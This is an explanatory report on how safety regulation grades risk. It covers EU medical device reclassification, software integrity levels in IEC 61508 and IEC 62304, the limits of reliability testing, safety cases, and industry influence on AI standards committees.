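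The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2003/12/EC* (2003) justifies moving breast implants out of class IIb in one substantive sentence, which appeals to "the highest possible level of safety". It gives no rupture rate, although Frith mentions an American study in which 69 per cent of silicone implants had ruptured within ten years. It also does not explain why breast implants needed more scrutiny than other implants in that class. The political case had been made in the petitions and in Parliament, so there was little need to repeat it in the directive.

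Industry seems to have offered little opposition to reclassifying breast implants. During a review of the directive, some national regulators had wanted to move most implants to class III, which the manufacturers' association Eucomed strongly opposed. Medtech Insight's *Device Type Reclassification Urged As Alternative To EU Implant Proposal* reports that Eucomed preferred member states to move specific types of product. Breast implants fitted that approach, and only a few companies made them. Ibim Tariah of the British notified body BSI later called the change "a test case", according to The Gray Sheet's *International In Brief*.

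Classification rules also could not ensure that manufacturers followed the designs they submitted for review, even for devices in the higher class. In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The implants were in class III and a notified body had examined the design dossier, but the company did not follow it.

### Hips, knees and shoulders

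On 5 November 2002, France and Britain asked for the same change for all total joint replacements. The request affected some of the world's largest device companies, and the argument lasted almost three years.

The request was two pages long and had no annexes. It mainly argued that artificial joints do not always work properly the first time and that replacing them is especially risky. It also cited problems that arose after manufacturers made apparently minor changes to designs that had worked well. In class III, a notified body would have to examine the design dossier and later changes to it.

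The best record of the resistance is Oppenheimer's *Reclassification of Medical Devices* (2003), a law firm's opinion for Eucomed. It is marked confidential but is on the public website of Team-NB, the notified bodies' association. Eucomed's main technical argument was that replacement joints fail mostly because of the surgeon's experience, the operating technique and the patient's condition, none of which a design review would improve. Eucomed also expected higher costs, less innovation and a shortage of notified bodies able to do the work. Manufacturers warned in The Gray Sheet's *European Industry Decries Broad MDD Regrouping Sought By UK, France* that hospitals might run short of hip implants.

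The lawyers focused on the words "duly substantiated", which the directive did not define. They thought a bare assertion of risk was not enough, and that the Commission could not lawfully propose anything until it had checked that the request contained evidence. They also thought the Commission had to consult scientists. They had noticed that members of the Commission's scientific committee wanted a say on devices, while the Commission preferred to keep the matter within the committee of member states, and they suggested that Eucomed could "leverage" this difference. If the scientists took up the question, there would be a good reason to postpone the vote.

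This is advice to a client, so it shows what the industry's lawyers considered but not whether Eucomed followed it. Its point about evidence was still fair. American manufacturers had just lost their petition on metal hips because they lacked valid public data, while two European governments could start a change in the opposite direction with two pages.

Some data did exist. The Independent had reported that, in studies from three hospitals, up to 21 per cent of 3M's Capital hips failed within five years, compared with a national average of 10 per cent after ten years. A gap that large is difficult to blame on surgeons alone. But the final directive does not mention the Capital hip. The hip's only link to the 2002 request is that, according to FDAnews' *New EC Rule Addresses Hip, Knee and Shoulder Joint Replacements*, the British regulator had acted out of concern about how hip implants were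 performing.

The Commission's working party reached an early compromise at a meeting on 24 June, probably in 2003, when it decided that the proposal might pass more easily if it covered only hips, knees and shoulders, as Clinica's *EU regulators to amend total joint reclassification proposal?* reported. Another suggestion, covered in Clinica's *Notified bodies' solution to avoid upgrading joint replacements*, was to leave the joints in class IIb and make notified bodies audit them more thoroughly. This would have dealt with the weak spot-checks directly, but it would also have let the same bodies whose checks the two governments found inadequate decide how much scrutiny to apply. One vote fell through because the translations were not ready, according to Clinica's *Setback for EU votes on joint reclassification and nomenclature*.

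*Commission Directive 2005/50/EC* (2005) finally put the three joints in class III. It gives far more reasons than its predecessor: hips and knees bear weight and more often need a second operation, younger people increasingly receive implants and need them to last, and long-term data are often missing before sale. It repeats the point about small design changes. It still contains no failure rates, and it records that the committee's opinion was in favour but does not give the votes.

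| | Breast implants | Hips, knees and shoulders |
|---|---|---|
| Directive adopted | 3 February 2003 | 11 August 2005 |
| New class applied from | 1 September 2003 | 1 September 2007 |
| Time limit for products already certified | 1 March 2004 | 1 September 2009 or 2010, depending on the procedure used before |

Makers of breast implants had thirteen months from adoption to the end of the transition, while makers of artificial joints had four to five years. Industry therefore lost the argument over class but did rather well on scope and timing. Some of the extra time was surely necessary, because notified bodies had many more dossiers to examine.

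The Gray Sheet's *MHRA, Eucomed Agree Guidance Needed To Clarify Reclassification Process* reports that Steve Owen of the British regulator thought guidance on how much evidence a reclassification requires would prevent such friction in future. Eucomed agreed that guidance was needed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which replaced the directive in May 2021, widened this scope and wrote the exceptions into the classification rules. The rule for implants now puts breast implants and total or partial replacements of any joint in class III. France and Britain had asked for roughly this scope in 2002.

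### Rule 11 and the mole app

The 2017 regulation has 22 rules, and Rule 11 is entirely about software. The old rules treated software as a kind of powered equipment, which made little sense for a product that harms people through wrong information.

Consider a phone app that analyses a photograph of a mole and tells the user whether it looks like melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Under the directive, its maker would have reasoned as follows:

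1. Software on its own counts as an "active device", so the rules for powered equipment apply.
2. An active device for diagnosis is in class IIa if it sends energy into the body, makes images of radioactive tracers, or allows direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital processes such as heartbeat or breathing. The app does none of these.
3. All other active devices are in class I.

The company could therefore declare conformity itself, and no notified body had to see the app before sale. Under Rule 11 the reasoning changes:

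1. The app provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so it is at least class IIa.
2. If those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, it is class IIb. A false alarm could lead a doctor to cut out a harmless mole.
3. If they may cause death or irreversible deterioration, it is class III. A false "all clear" could persuade someone to ignore a melanoma until it has spread.

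The rule, read literally, moves the app from the lowest class to the highest. In 2019 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national experts, issued guidance that softens this by considering how much the information influences care. For a critical condition, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, software that guides the next steps of care is in class IIb, and software that only informs is in class IIa. The company has some choice because it writes the statement of intended purpose, and it could describe almost the same program as a diagnostic tool or as an aid for dermatologists who will examine the patient anyway. The second description is mostly a change of wording unless the company then restricts sales to dermatologists.

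Like Britain's 1996 defence standard, Rule 11 grades software by how severe the harm could be and leaves out how likely it is. An app that misses one melanoma in 10,000 gets the same class as an app that misses one in five.

The Commission's 2012 proposal had no separate rule for software, and negotiators added Rule 11 later. Manufacturers complained that it left almost no diagnostic software in class I. A small company that had signed its own declaration of conformity now needed a certified quality system and had to wait for a notified body. A higher class can also affect a device's status under the AI Act, which, as adopted in 2024, treats AI devices that need a notified body as high-risk.

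The case for the stricter rule is still strong for software like the mole app. Under the old rules, a program that told people they did not have cancer got no outside scrutiny, although a thermometer with a measuring function got some. Software also spreads quickly, and every copy has the same errors. The case is weaker for the many programs that give a doctor one more piece of information. Rule 11 puts these in class IIa even if a mistake could do very little harm, because that is the lowest class it assigns to anything used in diagnosis or treatment.

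Much of Rule 11's effect is still to come, because a 2023 amendment lets software that was in class I before May 2021 stay on the market under the old rules until the end of 2028. To qualify, the maker must have applied to a notified body and must not change the product significantly. The rule may change before then. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the regulation with a milder Rule 11, which would put some software in lower classes.

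Among many changes beyond the software rule, the proposal would let manufacturers of high-risk devices rely more on equivalence to existing products. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, wants the EU to drop this provision or attach specific controls to it, because it expects more safety problems. The history of metal-on-metal hips supports this concern. The alliance also wants closer long-term monitoring of implants, since the proposal would end the five-year limit on certificates and some faults appear only later. In June 2026 it was still seeking amendments.

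### Software classes written by a committee

Most companies write medical device software using IEC 62304, a 2006 international standard on the software's life cycle, because a device's class does not specify how to write its software. The standard's committee created three separate classes for software. Software is in class A if it cannot injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Class C has the most requirements, including a detailed design for every unit of the program.

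The letters are unrelated to the device classes. A small program that only records battery use can be class A even in a class III implant. The standard also lets a team divide its software into parts with different classes if it can show that the parts are properly separated.

The 2006 text required the team to assume that any software failure that could lead to a hazard would happen, so the scale measured severity and not probability. The class could drop only if a hardware safeguard reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and then by just one step, from C to B or from B to A.

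The 2015 amendment changed the order of the questions. A team now asks first whether the software can contribute to a hazardous situation, and then whether the risk is still unacceptable after accounting for safeguards outside the software. If the risk is acceptable, the software is class A, however severe the injury could have been without them. Otherwise, severity decides between B and C. The external safeguards may now include a separate software system or a medical procedure as well as hardware.

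| | 2006 text | After the 2015 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that can lower the class | Hardware only | Anything outside the software, including medical procedures |
| Largest possible reduction | One step | From C to A |
| System testing in class A | Not required | Required |

Under the 2006 text, the mole app was class C because a missed melanoma can kill and a phone has no hardware that would catch the mistake. Under the amended text, its makers could argue that the app is class A because a dermatologist examines every patient whatever the app shows, so the remaining risk is acceptable.

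Such an argument may be correct, but it depends on how people behave. A dermatologist whose own assessment has matched the app's result several hundred times may start to look less carefully at the moles it clears, and then the safeguard is no longer independent of the software. The amendment partly compensates by requiring more of class A than before. But it moves the hardest judgement from the standard to the manufacturer's risk analysis, where the manufacturer also decides which risks are acceptable.

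The committee then tried to write a second edition that would cover health software in general, including programs that are not medical devices. National bodies rejected the draft in 2021, and the committee had to start the revision again.

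## Deciding what each level requires and whether it can be shown

IEC 62304 attaches no failure rates to its classes of medical software, but IEC 61508 gives each SIL both a failure rate and a set of methods. Readers of IEC 61508 may therefore assume that using the methods will achieve the rate. Engineers have argued for more than twenty years about whether it does.

### From a SIL to a list of methods

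Part 3 of the standard covers software, and IEC's December 1997 draft of it grades techniques in 19 tables. At each SIL, a technique is highly recommended (HR), recommended, "positively not recommended" (NR), or has no recommendation. For example, artificial intelligence that corrects faults is NR from SIL 2 upwards. A team that omits an HR technique or uses an NR one must give its reasons and get the assessor to agree to them. The hardware tables in Part 2 are similarly flexible, according to Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*.

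The grades of formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving things about software, rise with the SIL, but the alternatives listed beside them matter just as much:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: formal methods | None | R | R | HR |
| Specification: semi-formal methods | R | R | HR | HR |
| Design: formal methods | None | R | R | HR |
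| Design: semi-formal methods | R | R | HR | HR |
| Design: structured methods | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Verification: formal proof | None | R | R | HR |

A team can develop SIL 4 software without using formal methods. The specification table lists formal and semi-formal methods as alternatives, and a team needs only one of them, so it can specify the software with state-transition diagrams and no proofs. The alternatives for design include structured methods, which are already highly recommended at SIL 1. Formal proof has no listed alternative in verification, but a team may still leave it out if the assessor accepts its reasons.

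The 2010 edition still treated formal methods as a single technique, as Ladkin (2012) complained in *Hot Issues in Software Safety Standardisation*. According to the mailing-list post *Collected stopgap measures*, most members of a German working group in 2010 opposed any assurance of critical software based on formal methods. The group agreed on a proposal by October 2016, and it reached the IEC in March 2018. The resulting technical specification, IEC (2024), has an annex on the properties that each technique can assure. The annex is more useful than a grade because a team can see from it what it gets for its effort. However, the IEC aims the document at software that already starts from a formal safety specification.

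Since the assessor can approve so many exceptions, IEC 61508 also sets how independent the assessor must be at each level. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. The levels in between allow some choice, depending on how new and complex the design is.

The hardware requirements for each level include redundancy. If 90 to 99 per cent of failures in a complex component, such as a microprocessor, are either safe or detected, the standard's usual route allows a single channel to serve a SIL 2 function. With the same hardware, a SIL 3 function must keep working after one hardware fault, and a SIL 4 function after two. IEC's 2000 catalogue of techniques includes majority voters, which compare several channels and follow the majority.

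Copies of one faulty program fail together, however many channels run them, so the 1997 draft recommends "diverse programming", in which separate teams write different versions, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times as reliable as one version, which is less than the factor of ten between neighbouring SILs.

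### Three billion hours

Engineers could skip the argument about methods if they could simply measure how often the finished software fails. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than λ, engineers must test for so long that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through:

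e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. Running many copies at once shortens the wait:

| Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours | One unit | 100 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 340 years | 3.4 years |
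| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years | 34 years |

An annex to IEC 61508 contains the same calculation. It uses the strict end of each band, which gives 3 billion hours of testing at SIL 4 and 3 million at SIL 1, although 300,000 hours would support a claim to the lenient end of SIL 1. If the software fails during the test and the developers fix it, they have a new program and must restart the count of hours from zero.

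Shutdown systems are easier to test because the requirement is a number of demands. The annex's figure for SIL 4 is 300,000 demands without a failure. A test rig that simulates one demand a minute would complete them in about seven months.

Probabilistic testing runs software on a realistic random sample of inputs to estimate how often it fails. The 1997 draft gives it no recommendation at SIL 1 but highly recommends it at SIL 4, and Daniels and Tudor report that the 2010 edition still highly recommends it at SIL 4. This grading makes sense for a shutdown system, but it looks odd for a function that runs continuously, because the test is then practical at SIL 1 and infeasible at SIL 4.

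*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines whether any other evidence could close the gap between the reliability required and what testing can show. It uses Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's prior beliefs with the test results. For someone with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a 50 per cent chance of running for another t hours. Showing a median time to the next failure of a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who wants to show a median of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must practically believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts.

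A method's track record gives only limited support for such a belief. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Debugging also has diminishing returns, because it removes the faults that cause frequent failures first and leaves the rare ones. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Formal proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the software and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

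Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could validate such extreme targets for complex software, but they still saw a point in having them. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years, which is a reasonable goal when each aircraft has many critical systems.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers could simulate far more testing, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the check on each answer were correct. They denied having set a universal limit such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because the limit depends on the system and on what people can find out about it. Meanwhile, the targets had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a probability of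 failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, and that of the EPR, a newer reactor design proposed for Britain, needed 10⁻⁹.

They also put more emphasis on confidence. Careful development is meant to leave no faults, so evidence of it mainly helps in estimating the chance that the software is perfect. It is little help in judging whether imperfect software fails once in a thousand years or once in a million. In their view, linking development practices to failure rates, as some standards do, confuses these two questions.

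Daniels and Tudor reject the statistical approach for most software. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day. A hundred copies would together have run for 3.5 million hours, enough by the formula to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, and all hundred would fail at once. The formula assumes that past operation is a fair sample of future operation, and running more copies doesn't help if none of them has yet reached 29 February. This is a good reason to distrust large totals of operating hours from short tests. It doesn't justify the failure rates attached to SILs, though, because nobody can confirm those rates for software that is hard to test statistically.

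### Whether higher levels fail less often

Short (2019), a retired signalling engineer, writes in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* that when the railways adopted SILs, the link between SIL 4 methods and SIL 4 failure rates was based on expert opinion. The committees held that opinion, and the industry endorsed it in the public enquiry on the drafts. Short tried to check it against experience.

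The study covered ETCS units on board trains and four types of interlocking, the equipment that keeps signals from authorising conflicting movements. All could credibly be rated SIL 4. Together they had run for about 710 million hours with no known accident from an unsafe failure. To avoid a rate of zero, Short assumed one accident, which gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

SILs concern dangerous failures, though, and most of those cause no accident. Short estimated the ratio of dangerous failures to accidents from cases of British trains passing a signal at danger, about one in 500 of which led to an accident. Allowing for 100 to 1,000 dangerous failures per accident, Short arrived at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is the SIL 2 band.

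The result does not show that the equipment is that bad, because with zero accidents the estimate depends mostly on how many hours Short could count, and many manufacturers publish no sales figures. A rough allowance for the missing equipment brought the rate down to 10⁻⁸, at the edge of SIL 4. The 95 per cent formula, however, would give a rate three times as high as Short's. The bigger limitation is that the study includes only SIL 4 equipment, so it cannot show that SIL 4 does better than SIL 2. Short also notes that the railway software standard, EN 50128, gave SIL 3 and SIL 4 the same measures, so there is reason to doubt that SIL 4 software should do better than SIL 3 software.

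The aviation software standard DO-178B has its own scale, with level A the most demanding. Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, reports a 2001 study in which German and Mooney analysed avionics code from levels A and B. They counted anomalies, which are flaws in the code, rather than failures in service, and found no significant difference between the two levels. The programming language mattered much more. Code in C had one anomaly in every 6 to 60 lines, while code in SPARK, a language designed for mathematical checking, had one in every 250. About 1 per cent of the anomalies had implications for safety. Because A and B are neighbouring levels, the study doesn't show whether level A code is better than code from the lowest level.

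Other counts suggest that error rates vary widely between developers. Ladkin (2017), in *Bursting the anti formal methods bubble*, cites about 23 errors per 1,000 lines in the software of the C-130J transport aircraft, 1.4 of them safety-critical. Ladkin (2005) gives 0.22 and 0.04 per 1,000 lines for projects by Praxis, a British company known for formal methods. The counts may not be strictly comparable, and none is a failure rate. But if the gap between companies is even a tenth as large as it looks, a buyer may learn more from who wrote the software and how than from its integrity level.

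A proper test would compare dangerous failures per hour across software built to different SILs. None of these studies does that, and a fair comparison would be hard because higher levels often cover different kinds of function. Some of the data may exist. Short has no doubt that railways and suppliers record failures, but they rarely publish them. Short did find Shooman's analysis of US aviation databases, which suggested fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still saw little hard evidence that the recommended practices work, and they found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what following a SIL's practices shows.

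### What the tables can and cannot promise

Among critics of the tables, Redmill warns that a SIL 3 process does not guarantee a SIL 3 system. Redmill also cites Lindsay and McDermid, who wanted standards to include a way to judge whether a system had achieved its level. McDermid (2001) questioned whether risk varies with the level and proposed looking at evidence about the product itself.

Thomas wanted to abandon SILs. A graded table makes sense only if the stronger methods reduce failures and cost too much to use everywhere. He saw little evidence that many of the recommended methods reduce failures. He argued that every project should use the ones that do, because avoiding mistakes is cheaper than finding them later. He also thought that impossible targets do harm, because engineers who cannot show that they have met the target turn to satisfying the standard instead.

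Some of these criticisms go too far. Thomas thought testing could not reasonably assure even SIL 1, but a company with 100 identical units could test for the lenient end of that band in four months if the units met realistic conditions. The cost argument is stronger for choosing a programming language than for hiring an outside organisation to assess a minor function. Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward proposed a milder remedy, which was to keep the levels but replace the selection tables with a scheme based on reasoned principles.

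The case for the tables is that they record what experienced engineers consider proportionate. A project has limited time and money, so someone has to decide which functions get the most attention. If every company decided alone, the careful ones would lose contracts to the careless. IEC's 1997 draft states that choosing techniques from its tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity, and that no formula can give the right combination for every application. Its HR techniques are supposed to be more effective than its R techniques, other things being equal. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that it is reasonable in principle to ask for stricter practices as the stakes rise.

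The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probability to systematic failures. Instead, it rates a component's "systematic capability" from 1 to 4, and a component rated 3 is suitable for functions up to SIL 3. But the same number appears beside a failure rate elsewhere in the standard, so buyers connect the two. The aviation standard DO-178C avoids this by warning that a software level does not imply a failure rate. This is the better choice for any committee that grades software, because it keeps the agreed judgement about effort without claiming a failure rate that nobody can check.

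### Replacing levels with an argument

Britain's Ministry of Defence went further in its 2004 issue of Def Stan 00-56. It dropped the SILs prescribed in the 1996 edition and asked contractors for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The contractor chooses the methods and has to explain why they are enough. Developers of frontier AI models have since borrowed the idea of a safety case.

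*Software Safety Arguments* organises such arguments by the ways in which software can fail, such as delivering an output too early or too late. Suppose a brake controller must respond within 50 milliseconds. Its developers could calculate the longest time that each part of the program can take and show that the total is 40 milliseconds. This assumes that the hardware works, which needs a separate argument. A reviewer can question the calculation or the assumption, but would have much less to examine if the developers said only that they had used the techniques for SIL 3.

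The weak point is how the different kinds of evidence are combined. Littlewood and Strigini had already observed in 1993 that engineers usually combine evidence from testing, process and experience informally, and often unconvincingly. A safety case records this reasoning but does not ensure that it is valid. Thomas wanted every case to start by accepting only independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing as evidence. The main parties would have to agree to any compromise and settle in advance who would be liable for an accident. The ministry's approach left much more room for judgement.

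The harshest criticism of safety cases followed the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. Most of the work on it predated the 2004 standard, and the fatal fire involved fuel and hot pipes, not software. But the same thing can happen to any safety case written by people who already know which conclusion they need. When a standard includes a table of techniques, even a complacent team has to do some work it would otherwise skip.

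## Judging how far industry shapes a standard

Many of the people who choose the techniques for each level, or the boundaries between levels, work for companies that will have to follow the standard. These companies often know the product best, but they also pay for every extra test. Their presence on a committee does not by itself show how much they influenced the standard, since a company can fill half the seats without moving a boundary, and another can shape the text with a single early draft.

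### Money, the pen, votes and data

Taking part in standards work is expensive because a company pays a membership fee to a national standards body, asks to join its delegation, and then covers an engineer's salary and travel for years. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites Yates and Murphy's history *Engineering Rules* on how this system arose. Engineers began writing standards because the market would have taken much longer to produce them and governments were rarely willing to try. Employers have generally paid for the work ever since.

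The EU subsidises some of the others. According to the European Commission, its average yearly grants are €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC, while Small Business Standards (SBS) received €1.65 million. The grants total about €4.2 million and cover standards on every subject, from toys to AI. The Commission says they offset most of these bodies' costs, but concedes that long projects and a lack of specialist skills still hold the bodies back.

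Supplying the draft text may influence a standard more than attending meetings does. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. This influence is hard to detect later because the company didn't need to push for an amendment.

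The convenor, who leads a working group, has a different kind of influence, over the agenda and when the group moves on. Convenors do not always come from large companies. SBS, which represents small firms, leads the group drafting the AI Act standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But small firms are also part of industry, and although they may want simpler paperwork than Microsoft would accept, they have at least as much reason to want requirements that are cheap to meet.

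Companies have no votes of their own, but one with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. An anonymous expert described to Corporate Europe Observatory people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, and said "they all have the same line manager". Other sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to sit on national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interest they are paid to represent.

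In ISO, seven national bodies can defeat a draft by voting against it if no more than 27 vote in total, because more than a quarter of the votes are then negative. Company employees don't cast these votes themselves. Each would first have to persuade a national committee, which is presumably easier in a country where only four people attend.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli draw on surveys of firms in Europe and the United States to examine how companies fare in this system. They argue that influence in ISO and IEC depends on how well a country's system fits the international one, as well as on wealth or expertise. European countries typically have one national body that hears of proposals early and speaks for the country. The United States has many competing standards organisations, which puts American firms at a disadvantage. If they are right, an American company would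 gain more influence from a European subsidiary than from another expert at home.

The last way industry shapes a standard is through its data, which a count of committee members does not measure. Manufacturers hold most of the records of how their products fail, a problem Short ran into when studying railway equipment. American law allowed only public evidence to be used in deciding the class of metal hips, but few standards committees have such a rule. If a company says that a stricter limit is unachievable, the other members may have no way to check.

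### The fight over formal proof

Def Stan 00-55, the British defence standard on software, was unusual because the customer wrote it. The Ministry of Defence circulated a draft in 1989 and issued an interim standard in April 1991. It wanted contractors to specify safety-critical software mathematically and to prove that the program met its specification. Contractors objected that this would be expensive and that too few engineers and tools could do the work.

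MacKenzie, a sociologist, covers the episode in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of attempts to prove things about computers. Much depended on what would count as a proof. The interim standard distinguished a formal proof, in which every step follows from stated rules of logic, from a "rigorous argument", which is closer to the outline a mathematician would publish. It allowed rigorous arguments as a lower level of assurance because formal proofs take up so much of skilled people's time.

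Companies had reason to care about the definition. The ministry's researchers had designed a microprocessor called VIPER, which was promoted as mathematically proven. Charter Technologies, which had licensed it, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that the claims of proof were misleading. The firm went out of business before a court heard the case.

The ministry wrote the standard and awarded the contracts, yet the standard still allowed for what contractors could deliver. Their lobbying may not have produced this concession, because the ministry employed people who had tried to prove large programs correct, and anyone who had tried that in 1990 would have known it was slow. The second edition, in 1997, covered software at all four SILs, so the ministry did not simply retreat. It kept prescribing methods until it switched to safety cases in 2004.

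### Who sits on JTC 21

The best-documented recent dispute concerns JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write AI standards, including those for the AI Act. Neither body publishes a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they took part, and also drew on public documents and interviews with more than ten participants. It found 143 people:

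| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's figure of 55 per cent combines companies and consultancies. Companies alone make up well under half. If seven of the 24 consultants really worked for public authorities or charities, companies and consultancies together would no longer have a majority.

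These numbers alone don't show that Big Tech in particular dominates. Over half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had one each. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, came from American companies, which is roughly as many as civil society had. But a few large companies had several representatives each. The group counted four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM and two of Amazon, and all four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei. Four colleagues can divide up the working groups and compare notes, so they probably have more influence than four unconnected representatives.

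In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It also said that more than 200 experts were registered and that a committee task force was still working on statistics.

In February 2026 the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different answer. The task force on inclusiveness had launched a questionnaire in March 2025 about nationality, gender and the interests people represented. The Commission said the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It also said it holds no official statistics on the question.

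These statements look contradictory, but they count different people:

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Commission, January 2025 | Committee questionnaire, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | 143 found online | Over 200 registered | Experts who answered |
| Source for affiliation | Mostly their online profiles | None given | Their own answers |
| Larger side | Companies and consultancies | Industry | Civil society, authorities, academics and independents |

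Suppose exactly 200 people were registered, including all 143 the campaigners found. That leaves 57 unknown. Industry's share would be 68 per cent if all 57 came from industry and 39 per cent if none did. So the questionnaire could be right even if the campaigners correctly classified everyone they found.

The 57 are unlikely to be a random sample. Consultants have an obvious reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, while civil servants gain little from it, so an online search would find too many consultants and too few officials. The questionnaire may be biased in the other direction, because a trade union official has chaired the task force since it began and people who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer its questions. The Commission's reply does not include a response rate.

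A self-employed consultant who advises technology companies could reasonably choose the category "independents", but Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted the same person as industry. Small Business Standards is hard to place in any two-way split, because the EU funds it as an under-represented interest and its members are businesses. Membership may also have changed between the two counts.

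The Commission's statement of January 2025 is the weakest evidence of the three. The Commission later explained that the committee's online platform lists which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. When it conceded the majority, it was therefore probably relying on an impression or accepting the figures in the question it was answering. Outsiders can't read the full results of the questionnaire, which are on the same platform.

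### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of the experts and the minutes of one working group. The Commission answered in August that it held no documents listing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. By then the Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open the minutes to the public.

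Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from a building in Dublin whose floors cracked because of faulty crushed stone. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone because such standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. The Court also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting. Anjinho found this duty hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it.

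In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

The European Commission replied that it takes its monitoring duty seriously. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without votes, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. But the Commission read the second judgment narrowly. A standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the Commission sees no overriding public interest in disclosing drafts, minutes or agendas. It also said it must refuse access to these papers where disclosure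 would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

This reading of the judgment is defensible, but it is little help to someone who wants to know why a requirement disappeared. The public gains a right to the text once changing it has become very difficult. Before then, anyone can comment on the enquiry draft through a national body, but they cannot learn from this process who asked for earlier changes.

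Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work, but that transparency remained a problem, and that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also cover minutes and lists of participants. She asked to meet by mid-June to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

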